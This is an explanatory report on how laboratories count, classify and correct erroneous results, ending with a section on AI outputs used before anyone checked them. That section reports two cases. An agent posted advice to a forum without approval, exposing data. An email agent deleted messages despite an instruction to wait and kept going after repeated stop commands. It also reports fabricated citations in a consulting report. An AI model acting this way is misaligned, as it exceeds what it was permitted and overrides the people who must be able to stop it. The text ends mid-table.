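Kappa is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. The four reviewers at the hospital that developed the system had a median kappa of 0.878 (range 0.842 to 0.914). When seven institutions classified 30 reports using one page of instructions, the median fell to 0.624 (range 0.311 to 0.898).

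These kappa scores can be roughly converted to rates of agreement. If reviewers use the four categories in the proportions seen in 2004, they will agree about 33 percent of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.878 then corresponds to agreement on about 92 percent of reports, 0.624 to about 75 percent, and 0.311 to about 54 percent. The classification therefore works well for following trends within one trained department. Comparisons between hospitals are less reliable, because reviewers may categorize about a quarter of the same amendments differently.

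Reviewers can also agree closely on how to classify the listed amendments even if the list is incomplete. They won't classify a cancer diagnosis that was mislabeled as an addendum if nobody put it on the list.

### Error rate and detection

An amendment to repair an error requires a mistake in a final report and somebody who notices it. This gives a simple identity:

amendment rate = error rate × share detected

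The error rate here is the number of errors in released final reports per 1,000 reports. The share detected is the fraction of those errors that someone finds and corrects. The identity holds if each detected error produces one amendment and nothing else does, so the amendment count must exclude additions and other changes that don't correct an error. Errors that staff catch before release are also excluded.

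The invented figures below show how misleading the amendment rate can be on its own.

| Laboratory | Errors per 1,000 reports | Share detected | Amendments per 1,000 | Uncorrected errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before extra reviews | 5 | 30% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| A, after extra reviews | 5 | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 10 | 10% | 1.0 | 9.0 |

A laboratory's amendment rate depends on how many of its errors it finds, as well as how many it makes. If a laboratory reviews more of its released reports and finds twice as many errors, its amendment rate doubles even though its pathologists are no more or less accurate than before. Patients are better off because fewer mistakes stay in their records. A laboratory that finds few of its errors can have the lowest amendment rate and still make the most errors.

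Laboratory A could estimate its error rate by having reviewers reread a random sample of final reports. If they reread 2,000 reports before the extra reviews and found seven uncorrected errors, the rate of uncorrected errors would be 3.5 per 1,000. Adding the 1.5 amendments per 1,000 gives a total of 5 errors per 1,000, of which the laboratory had been detecting 30 percent. Such estimates are imprecise because errors are rare. With only seven found, the true rate of uncorrected errors could be from about 1.4 to 7.2 per 1,000, and the reviewers will probably miss some errors too.

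### Evidence that looking harder changes the count

Reviewing reports before release should lower the amendment rate because it keeps errors out of final reports, while reviewing them after release should raise the rate because it finds more of the errors that remain.

Nakhleh and Zarbo's figures follow this pattern. Laboratories that routinely reviewed slides after completing the report had 1.6 amendments per 1,000 cases, compared with 1.2 for those that reviewed them beforehand and 1.4 for those with no routine review. (The abstract prints "per 100" for the last figure, evidently a slip.) The differences were small and not statistically significant. Volmar and colleagues found a larger gap, with a median of 6.7 defects per 1,000 at institutions that reviewed a set percentage of cases after release and 3.8 at the others, though a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

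Institutions that reviewed difficult cases after release recorded fewer specimen defects, with a median of 0.0 per 1,000 compared with 0.4, which fits less neatly with the survey's other findings. Reviewing cases together may teach pathologists to notice inadequate samples earlier, or the result may be due to chance, since the survey tested many associations. Institutions that trained pathologists had 8.5 defects per 1,000, compared with 5.0 elsewhere. Trainees might make more mistakes, or more people might be looking at each case. The amendment rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

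The Detroit hospital's amendment rate rose while Meier and colleagues were developing their classification, from 2.8 per 1,000 cases in 2001 and 2.6 in 2002 to 3.4 in 2003 and 4.8 in 2004. Between 2003 and 2004, recorded defects increased by 60. Report defects increased by 62, misidentifications fell by 19, and the other two categories rose slightly. Meier and colleagues suggest that staff were paying closer attention to reports because of the study, so they caught more misidentifications before release and noticed the kind of minor faults in released reports that they had previously overlooked.

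Report defects rose sharply again in 2005, apparently for a different reason. The hospital had introduced a computer system that moved the preparation of final reports from four transcriptionists to 16 pathologists, which probably increased the number of actual mistakes. A manager who saw only the rising count could have treated both increases as the same problem.

To leave fewer errors in microbiology reports unrecorded, another group at the same hospital switched from asking technologists to report their own mistakes to recording them automatically (Hogan, Ahsan and colleagues, 2019, *Reducing Culture Reporting Errors in the Microbiology Laboratory*). Managers tracked each technologist's errors, gave immediate feedback and required retraining after a set number in a month. Recorded errors fell from 0.5 per 1,000 tests in 2013 to 0.1 in 2018, while the number of cultures rose by 32 percent.

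Better detection would have raised the count, so a fall of 80 percent suggests that technologists made fewer mistakes. That conclusion depends on the new system detecting errors as well in 2018 as it did at the start. Technologists who face retraining also have a reason to keep errors out of the record, although automatic recording gives them less opportunity to do so than self-reporting did.

Some laboratories did not count corrections until they were asked to. In an earlier survey of the Pacific Northwest network, 130 laboratories said they did not formally monitor corrected reports, and 49 of those later completed LaBeau's eight-week count. One doctor's office called the exercise "a great eye-opener" and reported a surprising number of errors, which it had presumably been making at a similar rate before it started counting.

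### Some errors are easier to find than others

The share of errors detected also differs by type. In Detroit, clinicians found 29 of the 44 misidentifications but only five of the 53 misinterpretations. A surgeon who operated on a patient's left breast will notice a report about the right one, but usually cannot tell that a pathologist misread a slide. The same pattern appears across Volmar's 73 institutions, where pathologists found 73.5 percent of misinterpretations and clinicians found 44.6 percent of misidentifications, more than any other group.

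Misinterpretations therefore tend to be found when another pathologist sees the case. In 2004, 26 of Detroit's 53 misinterpretations (49 percent) were found through conferences such as *tumour boards*, where specialists discuss patients with cancer. Meier and colleagues elsewhere give the share as 83 percent, but that figure divides all 44 amendments that came from conferences by the 53 misinterpretations, and 18 of those 44 were for other kinds of defect. Conferences still found the most misinterpretations. Ordinary pathologist review outside them found only two, and new information, such as a later specimen, led to the discovery of 12.

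A misread slide is less likely to be corrected if the patient's case never goes to a conference. If tumour boards mostly discuss patients already diagnosed with cancer, they will seldom see a cancer that a pathologist mistook for benign tissue. That mistake may be discovered only when the disease progresses. The laboratories in Nakhleh and Zarbo's study recorded amendments for five months or until they had 50, so a mistake discovered two years later would not have counted against the period in which it was made.

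Unequal detection can also make the less common error look more common. Suppose that per 1,000 reports, a laboratory makes two misidentifications and detects 80 percent of them, but makes four misinterpretations and detects only 20 percent. It will issue an average of 1.6 amendments for misidentification and 0.8 for misinterpretation. Misidentification will look twice as common as misinterpretation when it is actually half as common, and a manager might spend the training budget on labeling as a result.

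The Australasian programme tries to allow for this. Its advisory committee rates the consequences of each type of incident from 1 to 5. Each laboratory rates the incident's probability and the difficulty of detecting it, also from 1 to 5, and multiplies the three ratings. In Jayanetti's example, haemolysed samples from inpatients score 2 × 5 × 1 = 10, because they do little harm, are frequent, and are nearly always noticed by staff. A monthly error that delays a cancer diagnosis and almost always goes unnoticed would score 4 × 3 × 5 = 60. The method rightly gives more weight to hidden errors, but laboratories must guess at some of the ratings. If staff detect fewer than 5 percent of errors of one kind, they can't know from their records whether such errors happen every month or every week. Jayanetti and colleagues acknowledge that samples taken from the wrong patient are probably more common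 than their data show.

### Why CAP sets no acceptable number

Committee members answering a laboratory's question in CAP TODAY said that CAP's accreditation checklist does not set an acceptable monthly number of amended reports. They said the factors that affect amendment rates include case difficulty, whether a second pathologist must read cases before release, whether the laboratory actively looks for errors, which changes it calls amendments, and what its computer systems can record. CAP instead requires laboratories to have a process that limits harm from significant changes, including prompt notice to the responsible clinician.

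The detection identity is another reason not to set a maximum. A laboratory can meet any limit on amendments by making fewer errors or by finding fewer, and finding fewer takes less work. In the invented example, a limit of two per 1,000 would penalise laboratory A for adding reviews and approve laboratory B. A minimum would be no better, since it could encourage staff to amend trivial details or penalise a laboratory that makes few mistakes.

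Others do publish benchmarks. Volmar and colleagues offer their rates for this purpose, though the institutions in their survey ranged from 0.9 defects per 1,000 at the 10th percentile to 13.5 at the 90th. The Australasian programme flags any laboratory above the 80th percentile. A flag only prompts an investigation and carries no automatic penalty, so it is more defensible than a pass mark. For amended reports, however, this method will flag some of the laboratories that look hardest for mistakes and miss any that don't look. It is therefore also worth asking laboratories with unusually low rates how they search for errors.

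CAP TODAY recommends that laboratories monitor the rate of each type of amendment and investigate unexpected changes. For example, a hospital might install a new ordering system in its operating theatres that fills in patients' histories automatically and sometimes gets them wrong. The laboratory would then see more amendments for incorrect information, even though it didn't cause the errors. Comparing a laboratory's current rates with its past rates is useful only if the effort to find errors stays about the same.

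Rates are less useful for rare, serious mistakes, because one missed cancer barely changes a monthly figure. For these, CAP TODAY recommends a rule that triggers individual review, for example whenever an amendment changes a diagnosis from negative to positive or the reverse. Such a change may have an innocent explanation, since experts can draw the line between two diagnoses in different places, or it may be an early sign that a previously reliable pathologist's performance is declining.

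### Changes made before the final report

Counts of amended reports are a poor measure of how reliable preliminary results are, because laboratories generally treat an update before the final report as part of normal testing. One study of 480 corrected microbiology reports excluded routine updates made before a result was final. That is reasonable if the aim is to study mistakes in final reports, because replacing "Gram-positive cocci" with "*Staphylococcus aureus*" doesn't correct an error, and counting every such update would make the real corrections hard to find.

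The exclusion becomes a problem when an update contradicts an earlier result that a doctor may have used. In Schifman's comparison, 1.2 percent of preliminary Gram stain results disagreed with the final culture. At that rate, if a laboratory phones 1,000 Gram stain results to wards, the culture will later contradict about 12 of them. If staff replace all 12 before finalising the reports and then correct two final reports for other reasons, the count of corrected final reports will be two per 1,000. That count will omit the 12 contradicted results, even if doctors changed treatment because of every one.

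Software settings help determine which changes a laboratory can count. In one microbiology laboratory's procedure, *Corrected and Supplemental Reports*, editing a test comment creates a corrected or supplemental report only if the original was already final. When a technologist edits a final comment, the software displays a list of corrections with a tick box. Leaving the box ticked adds a "corrected report" banner and prompts for the reason, while unticking it produces a supplemental report. The laboratory also treats a change to a wrongly identified organism as a correction even when the report is preliminary, so its total includes some errors in preliminary reports as well as errors in final ones.

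In surgical pathology, Nakhleh and Zarbo partly captured such changes by counting changes to a preliminary written diagnosis as a separate category of amended report. These made up 15.6 percent of the amended reports, or roughly 490. Dividing 490 by all 1.67 million cases gives about 0.3 per 1,000, but most of those cases may never have had a preliminary written diagnosis. To find out how often such a diagnosis changes, the laboratories would have needed to divide by the number of preliminary written diagnoses they issued.

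A microbiology laboratory could do the same for its early results by recording how many it releases and how many a later result contradicts. HL7's "modified" status, for reports changed before they are final, could help staff find possible contradictions if the laboratory's software supports it. Someone would still have to separate the contradictions from ordinary updates and check whether the doctor had already acted on the earlier result.

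## How does a laboratory correct a result that people have already used?

A doctor who has read a wrong result may already have prescribed a drug or copied the number into a letter to another clinic, so the laboratory has to do more than change the value in its own system. It has to tell people about the mistake, send them a corrected report and keep the original. US rules require all three steps, but they focus on the doctor who ordered the test, and a correction can miss a colleague who has since taken over the patient's care.

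### Legal duties

Section 493.1291(k) in Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets out what a laboratory must do when it finds an error in a result it has reported:

- promptly notify the person who ordered the test and, if someone else is using the result, that person too
- promptly issue a corrected report to the same people
- keep copies of both the original report and the corrected one.

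Federal inspectors use *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees US clinical laboratories. The manual quotes the same wording and explains how to apply it. An error can lie in the patient's identity, the result, the reference range or the interpretation. The rule gives no deadline in hours. Inspectors judge promptness by when the laboratory found the error, when it told the doctor, whether it had contact details and how serious the error was.

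The corrected report must clearly show the corrected result and identify it as a correction. Because the laboratory keeps the old version, inspectors also ask how it prevents staff from giving out the wrong result again by phone, on paper or electronically.

The rules are stricter for cytology, the examination of loose cells, as in cervical screening. A corrected cytology report must also give the basis for the correction, and CMS says the laboratory should send it to all known recipients of the incorrect report. For other tests, CMS mentions only the person who ordered the test, their agent and anyone named on the order as responsible for using the result.

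### What professional guidance adds

Sometimes a laboratory knows that a result is wrong before it knows the right one. In that case, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics* (Podolar, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2026) tells Croatian laboratories to withdraw the report immediately and inform the responsible physician. Staff should identify the cause, test a new sample if possible and release a new report. They should clearly label both the withdrawn report and its replacement. The laboratory should also record every such event and review the figures at least once a year.

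A doctor who receives a second report on the same patient and the same test could easily mistake it for a duplicate and file it unread. *Recommendations for reporting results of diagnostic genomic testing* (Deans, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) says that an amended genetic report must refer to every earlier report, state that it replaces them and highlight what has changed. The laboratory must send it to all clinicians associated with the original referral, and needs a policy for making sure they know it isn't a duplicate.

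*Gestión del proceso posanalítico en los laboratorios clínicos*, the Spanish text of the guidance by López Yeste and colleagues, calls for the date of the change, the name of the person responsible and a short explanation of the reason. Some laboratories issue cumulative reports, which list a patient's results over time. These must also keep both the original entry and the correction, so that a doctor who looks up the patient months later can see that the value changed.

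### A wrong-patient potassium result, step by step

Suppose a nurse draws blood from Mr Brown but puts Mrs Adams's label on the tube. The laboratory measures a low potassium of 2.9 mmol/L and releases it under Mrs Adams's name. She has no earlier result to compare it with, and her doctor orders a potassium infusion. More than an hour later, the nurse finds Mr Brown's unused label, realises what happened and phones the laboratory.

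Adventist HealthCare's *Error Detection and Correction* (2020), the procedure for two US hospitals and an emergency centre, sets out what the laboratory does next. The technologist first calls whoever is caring for Mrs Adams. The person who answers repeats the patient's name, record number, test and result, to show that they have understood. The laboratory has no correct result to give yet, so the technologist tells them that the 2.9 isn't hers.

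The technologist then opens the result and replaces the number with a code that prints a warning. The software adds the time of the correction and the old value. The table shows what a doctor would see in Mrs Adams's chart, assuming the ward sends a new sample.

| Time | Mrs Adams's potassium |
|---|---|
| 08:10 | 2.9 mmol/L |
| 09:40 | "Wrong patient tested, please disregard these results", followed by the name of the person who took the call, the date and the time. Corrected at 09:40, previously reported as 2.9 |
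| 10:50 | 4.6 mmol/L, from a new sample |

The 2.9 has moved from the result field to a comment. A doctor who comes on duty at 11:00 can see why a colleague ordered potassium for a patient who didn't need it, but software that graphs the result field should no longer plot the 2.9. Under St. Joseph Medical Center's *Error Correction Policy*, staff likewise leave the field blank and add a comment about the identification error. According to the University of Toledo's *Cancellation-Correction of Resulted Lab Tests* (2023), the software there also shows who made the change.

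Every other result from the tube is wrong too, and the technologist has to document the call beside each one. Values that the software calculates from a measurement need particular care. In one example in Adventist HealthCare's procedure, a technologist changes a creatinine result from 0.2 to 0.4 at the wrong point in the data-entry sequence. The software then fails to update the estimate of kidney function calculated from it, so a corrected report can still contain a number based on the error.

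Mr Brown may be in more danger than Mrs Adams by now, because the low potassium is his and nobody is treating it. The laboratory's error form for a mislabelled sample identifies both the patient whose blood was in the tube and the patient whose name was on it. It also includes photocopies of the labels and records who made the mistake and how it was discovered. The laboratory system emails a daily list of corrected results to the medical director and supervisors. A supervisor then checks that each corrected result has a form explaining the cause and any step to prevent a repeat.

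Only the ward can stop the infusion, and the read-back proves that someone there heard the correction but not that anyone acted on it.

### Amendment or addendum?

Henry Ford Hospital calls a change that only adds to a final report an addendum, and any other change an amendment. CAP, as Beaumont quotes it, defines a correction as a change "intended to correct an inaccuracy". The inaccuracy can be in the result, the patient's identity, the reference interval, the interpretation or other content. A practical way to tell an addition from a correction is to check whether anything in the earlier report is no longer true.

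| Change after the final report | Type | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory adds a result for one more antibiotic | Addendum | The earlier results still stand |
| The potassium belongs to another patient | Amendment, to correct an error | The result was false for this patient |
| The number was right but the reference interval was wrong | Amendment, to correct an error | The doctor may have taken an abnormal result for a normal one |
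| New research links a supposedly harmless genetic variant to disease | Amendment, with no laboratory error | The report was sound when issued, but its conclusion no longer holds |

The distinction matters because the legal duty to notify applies to errors, but the distinction is a poor guide to urgency. An addendum about one more antibiotic could identify the only drug that works, and a doctor who sees the word "addendum" might put off reading it for hours.

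Comments added to released results can be hard to classify. At Adventist HealthCare, staff don't fill in an error form when they add a comment that leaves the value unchanged, such as a note about haemolysis. But haemolysis means that a potassium reading of 6.1 may be falsely high, so the doctor should now interpret it differently. CAP's definition of a correction covers interpretation, so the note could well count as one, and a tally of error forms would miss it.

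Some numerical differences are too small to correct. Adventist HealthCare's core laboratory changes a released value only if the repeat differs by more than half the *total allowable error*, if the repeat is a critical value, or if the result belongs to someone else. Total allowable error is how far off a result can be and still be medically useful. If a laboratory set it at 0.4 mmol/L for potassium, the threshold for correction would be 0.2 mmol/L. A released 4.1 would stand if the repeat was 4.2, but would be corrected if the repeat was 4.5. Without such a limit, staff would phone wards about differences caused by the analyser's ordinary imprecision.

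Preliminary results get less protection. At Adventist HealthCare, changing a preliminary microbiology result doesn't produce a "corrected" statement, and the instructions for phoning the ward cover only finalised results. If the laboratory reports Gram-positive cocci on Monday and Gram-negative rods on Tuesday, the new entry may carry no notice to the doctor that Monday's result was wrong. CMS expects laboratories to keep copies of preliminary reports, but these mainly help someone investigating afterwards.

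Deans and colleagues have a better rule for genetic tests. An interim report must list the analyses still under way and avoid wording that sounds definitive. The final report must then refer to the interim one, say that it replaces it, and identify the new results. A blood culture report could do the same with little extra work, which would alert a doctor who had chosen a drug based on Monday's result.

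### Where corrections get lost

Often there is no record of even the phone call. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* (Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues, 2020) describes an analysis of corrected results at a large academic medical centre, where staff had documented notifying the responsible person in only 58 percent of cases. In the other 42 percent, the hospital can't tell from its records whether anyone called, so it also can't tell which doctors might still be relying on a wrong result.

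A patient may also have changed physicians by the time a correction reaches the office that ordered the test. Parkash, Domfeh and colleagues (2014), in *Are amended surgical pathology reports getting to the correct responsible care provider?*, traced 60 amended reports with changed diagnoses. In seven cases, the treating physician was no longer the one who had ordered the test. All seven patients had a malignant diagnosis, and only one of the treating physicians had the amended report in the patient's chart.

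The ordering physicians said they didn't forward amended reports that arrived after they had referred the patient because they assumed that the new physician received pathology updates automatically. The team found no documented harm in any of the seven cases. In one case with a significant amendment, the correct information had still entered the chart through a tumour board discussion. Seven cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the same misunderstanding could happen wherever one doctor takes a biopsy and another treats the cancer.

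The laboratory could have met its legal duty in each of these cases. CMS says a laboratory's responsibility under the federal laboratory rules ends when the authorised person and, if applicable, the individual responsible for using the results have received them. *Laboratory Requirements*, in the government's online eCFR, defines an authorised person as someone whom state law allows to order tests, receive results or both. An oncologist who takes over later may fit that definition, but the laboratory has no reason to know about the referral unless somebody tells it.

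Software could help, though Parkash's team found significant shortcomings in both electronic record systems it reviewed. Liberatore recommends sending corrected information to every display that shows the result, and automatically alerting the laboratory when the ordering clinician doesn't acknowledge a result. The alert would do little for a referred patient, because the ordering physician might acknowledge the correction and still not pass it on to the new physician. Updating every display is more promising, provided that the new physician can see one of them and has a reason to look again.

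Discharge from hospital causes similar problems. *Interventions to Improve Follow-Up of Laboratory Test Results Pending at Discharge*, a systematic review, reports that up to 23 percent of hospital patients go home with laboratory results still pending. The share of inpatients' tests that were followed up ranged from 20 to 69 percent. Mrazek and colleagues cite a survey in which physicians were unaware of 61.6 percent of the potentially actionable results that arrived after discharge. Of the results they had missed, 37.1 percent would have required a change in diagnosis or treatment, and 12.6 percent needed urgent action. Multiplying 61.6 percent by 37.1 percent suggests that about 23 percent of all the potentially actionable results called for a change and had gone unnoticed.

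Those figures cover results arriving for the first time, and corrections may well be missed more often. A hospital can give the patient's own doctor a list of pending tests at discharge, but it can't list an error that nobody has found yet. Beaumont's procedure addresses part of this problem by requiring technologists to create a follow-up task in the laboratory software for every correction to an outpatient's result. The task stays with the laboratory, which at least knows about the correction.

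### Looking back after a large-scale error

One faulty batch of reagent or one drifting analyser can affect hundreds of patients before anyone notices. *Finding and fixing large-scale laboratory errors* (Ford, 2013) describes how Mayo Clinic, a large US medical centre, handles such cases. In one year, its central laboratory issued more than 5.5 million billable results and recorded 2,053 events in which something went wrong. Staff revised results in 693 of them. Fifteen events, more than one a month, affected more than 20 patients each.

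Mayo's example began with a patient whose chloride result was extremely high and didn't fit the other electrolytes, the salts measured in the same panel. Staff repeated the test and got the same result. A resident then asked Nikola Baumann, the laboratory's co-director, whether something could be interfering with the method. Samples from the same patient had also gone to the central laboratory, where the chloride was normal. The cause was a common over-the-counter medicine that affected only the analyser in the emergency laboratory. Repeating the test hadn't revealed the error because the medicine was still in the sample.

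Mayo works through a checklist whose early questions are what went wrong, for how long, and whether the laboratory can safely go on testing. It may have to stop, test everything twice or send samples elsewhere. In this case, the emergency laboratory kept releasing normal chloride results and sent suspicious ones to the central laboratory for confirmation. It recognised them by a high chloride or by a low or negative *anion gap*, a check on whether the electrolytes are consistent with one another:

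anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate

With a sodium of 140, a chloride of 104 and a bicarbonate of 24, the gap is 12. If the medicine raises the chloride reading to 130, the gap becomes −14, which is physiologically improbable.

#### Finding the affected results

The staff didn't know at first how much of the medicine it took to distort a result, so they couldn't say how many patients were affected. They searched past data for falsely high chloride in patients known to be taking it. This was a sensible way to narrow the search, but it would miss patients whose charts didn't mention the medicine, which could easily happen with a drug that people buy for themselves.

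Affected results are much easier to find when the laboratory knows when the error started and ended. The University of Iowa Hospitals and Clinics' *Issues with Sodium and Chloride Measurements in Core Laboratory* (2023) told clinicians that some sodium and chloride results between 4 and 10 a.m. one day had been wrong. The laboratory retested every potentially affected sample and corrected the records. The wrong values were about 7 milliequivalents per litre too high on average, so a patient with a low sodium of 131 could have appeared normal at 138.

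Mayo's warning sign would probably not have caught Iowa's error. If sodium and chloride are both 7 too high, the errors cancel out in the anion gap. Each look-back therefore needs a search designed for its fault. The hardest cases may be those that start with a vague notice from a manufacturer, such as a warning of possibly erratic calcium results over three months. Baumann says a laboratory then has almost no way to identify the affected patients.

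#### Judging the harm and deciding whom to tell

To judge the harm, Mayo's laboratory directors asked clinicians what they would have done with a false chloride result. The clinicians said they don't interpret chloride on its own, which made a serious mistake less likely. The laboratory also individually contacted the physicians of the patients found in the search and asked whether they had based any decision on the result.

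All clinical staff received a newsletter about the interference and possible delays. A newsletter can prepare doctors for future results, but it doesn't identify which of last month's patients to check, so the individual contacts were also necessary. Paula Santrach, who presented the checklist with Baumann, warns laboratories that their work may not end with telling the doctor, and advises them to tell too many people rather than too few. Patients may also need to know, and the laboratory may have to offer a retest, decide who pays and arrange it for people who live far away. After another error, Mayo went public, opened a telephone line with counsellors and helped patients get retested.

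US cytology rules require laboratories to recheck a patient's earlier samples in some cases even when nobody suspects an error. When a laboratory finds cancer or a high-grade precancerous change in a cervical sample, it must review all the normal or negative gynaecological samples it still has from that patient's previous five years. If it finds a significant discrepancy that will affect her current care, it must notify her physician and issue an amended report. An old misreading may not affect her treatment, because her physician will by then know about the new diagnosis. In that case, this rule doesn't require the laboratory to tell anyone outside about the misreading.

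## How do AI outputs get used before anyone has checked them?

A laboratory that finds an error can look up who ordered the test, but an AI agent's work can reach people nobody has a record of, through a forum post or a published report. It can also take effect immediately as a computer command. In the cases below, the organisations and users had a disclaimer, a written policy or a direct instruction in place, but none of these stopped the output.

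### Unapproved advice at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026), based on internal messages and an incident report, says the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer was meant to see the answer.

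The advice was wrong, and another employee followed it. For almost two hours, Meta staff had access to company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity rating.

Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. It also found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question. Clayton said that a disclaimer in the footer identified it as a bot and that the employee's reply in the thread showed they knew this. Clayton also said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks".

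The agent posted the advice without approval, and posting it was itself an action with consequences, even though a person could have posted the same bad advice. The disclaimer labeled the answer as machine-written but apparently not as unchecked, so a reader could reasonably have assumed that the engineer who used the agent had read the answer before it appeared. HL7's proposed tag for AI-produced health data has the same weakness.

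### An instruction that an email agent lost

A month earlier, Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, had a similar problem with her own email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that could read and delete her messages. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

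The agent started deleting messages anyway. Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 to stop while it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Reports differ on how much email she lost. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) says the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails. "Entire" may be an exaggeration, because one command in the screenshot targets emails from before 15 February that were not on a keep list.

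Yue blames *compaction*. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and the shorter version left out her instruction to wait, so the agent carried out its later steps without it.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", because she had come to trust the agent after it worked well for weeks in a test inbox. But the test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction, so it could not have revealed the fault. Croatian guidance tells laboratories to test autoverification rules with values at and beyond every limit. Similarly, testing the agent on an inbox with tens of thousands of copied messages might have exposed the fault. Laboratories must also be able to suspend automatic release quickly, which Yue could not do with her agent.

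According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), the agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. If that promise exists only in the conversation, compaction can remove it as it removed the instruction.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* on 28 October 2025. The report described how companies around the world were using AI agents to serve customers. It stayed on KPMG's websites until June 2026, when GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations, published an investigation.

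GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* (2026) found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately identified a real source. Another 28 appeared to be altered versions of real sources, usually with the wrong title, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also checked whether the sources it could find supported KPMG's claims. The table combines the results of both checks.

| Citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Total |
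|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Altered | 11 | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Impossible to trace | – | – | – | 12 |

The count of five accurate citations out of 45 is a poor guide to how much of the report was true. Eleven of the altered citations led to a source that supported the claim, while only one of the five accurate citations fully did. A reviewer who checked only that each source existed would have missed some of the worst mistakes. For example, KPMG cited a Microsoft article as evidence that a Dutch telecoms company used AI agents, but the agents in the article were people. A claim about a Japanese railway's AI agents rested on a 2019 press release, published years before such products were on sale.

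GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding bad citations, but UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also told the Financial Times that KPMG's report described their use of AI incorrectly (The Next Web, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, 2026). In pathology, clinicians find many wrong-patient errors because they know the patient. UBS was similarly well placed to recognise a false claim about itself, but most readers were not.

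KPMG said it had removed the report and was reviewing how it came to be published. It said in a statement quoted in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* (2026) that it expects staff to follow its AI guidelines, including "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". In that statement, KPMG didn't say whether anyone had done this for the report. GPTZero suspects nobody did. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI's involvement is unconfirmed, though the errors look like those of a language model.

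By the time KPMG withdrew the report, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated material from it, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. A laboratory can phone the ward that received a wrong result, but KPMG had no list of everyone who had read or copied its claims.

Other professional firms have had similar problems. Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a report with AI errors, and EY withdrew a study that appeared to contain invented footnotes. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* (August 2026) reported fabricated citations in several PwC publications.

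### Why the type of failure matters

The failures in these cases differ, and a fix for one may do nothing for another, even though people might describe them all as a lack of human oversight.

| Failure | Example | A question that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | Meta's agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval | Can the output take effect if nobody approves it? |
| An instruction mistaken for a gate | Yue told her agent to wait, but it could still delete messages | What happens if the agent loses the instruction? |
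| A label not heeded | A footer at Meta identified the author as a bot | What should a reader do differently after seeing the label? |
| A required review that isn't effective | KPMG's guidelines called for people to verify sources | Would the review find an error that someone had planted? |

Meta's incident belongs in two rows because nothing stopped the agent's answer from reaching the forum, and a colleague then relied on it despite its label. Clayton's explanation covers only the colleague's decision. More careful staff might have prevented the data exposure, but the agent could still have posted anything.

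Yue's instruction was clear, so better wording probably wouldn't have helped. The agent had permission to delete messages throughout, and the only restriction was a sentence in the conversation that its software could discard. A gate has to work even when the agent ignores it, so the restriction has to be set outside the conversation.

KPMG's case is harder to place because a review may never have happened. Peer review of AI research is a clearer example of a review that took place and still missed errors. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. It found invented citations in at least 53, or a little over 1 percent, although each paper had been assigned at least three reviewers. Reviewers may reasonably concentrate on a paper's methods and results rather than look up every reference, but if they do, the paper's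 acceptance is not evidence that its references are real.

### How well do people catch AI errors?

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well human review of each AI output before release works in medicine. They asked primary care doctors to edit AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation, and planted errors in some of the drafts.

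The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* (2025). Epocrates adds that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies that only about 20 doctors took part. Epocrates also notes that drafts can reduce doctors' mental workload. That is the main reason to use them, but a doctor who thinks less about a reply may also be less likely to notice its errors.

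Clinicians seem to treat AI drafts more sceptically in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that in pilots with real patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Large numbers of unread drafts are therefore less likely to be reaching patients. But a clinician can shorten a draft and make it friendlier without noticing that the dose is wrong, so the editing doesn't show that clinicians catch the errors.

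Expertise helps people catch wrong AI outputs, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
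|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
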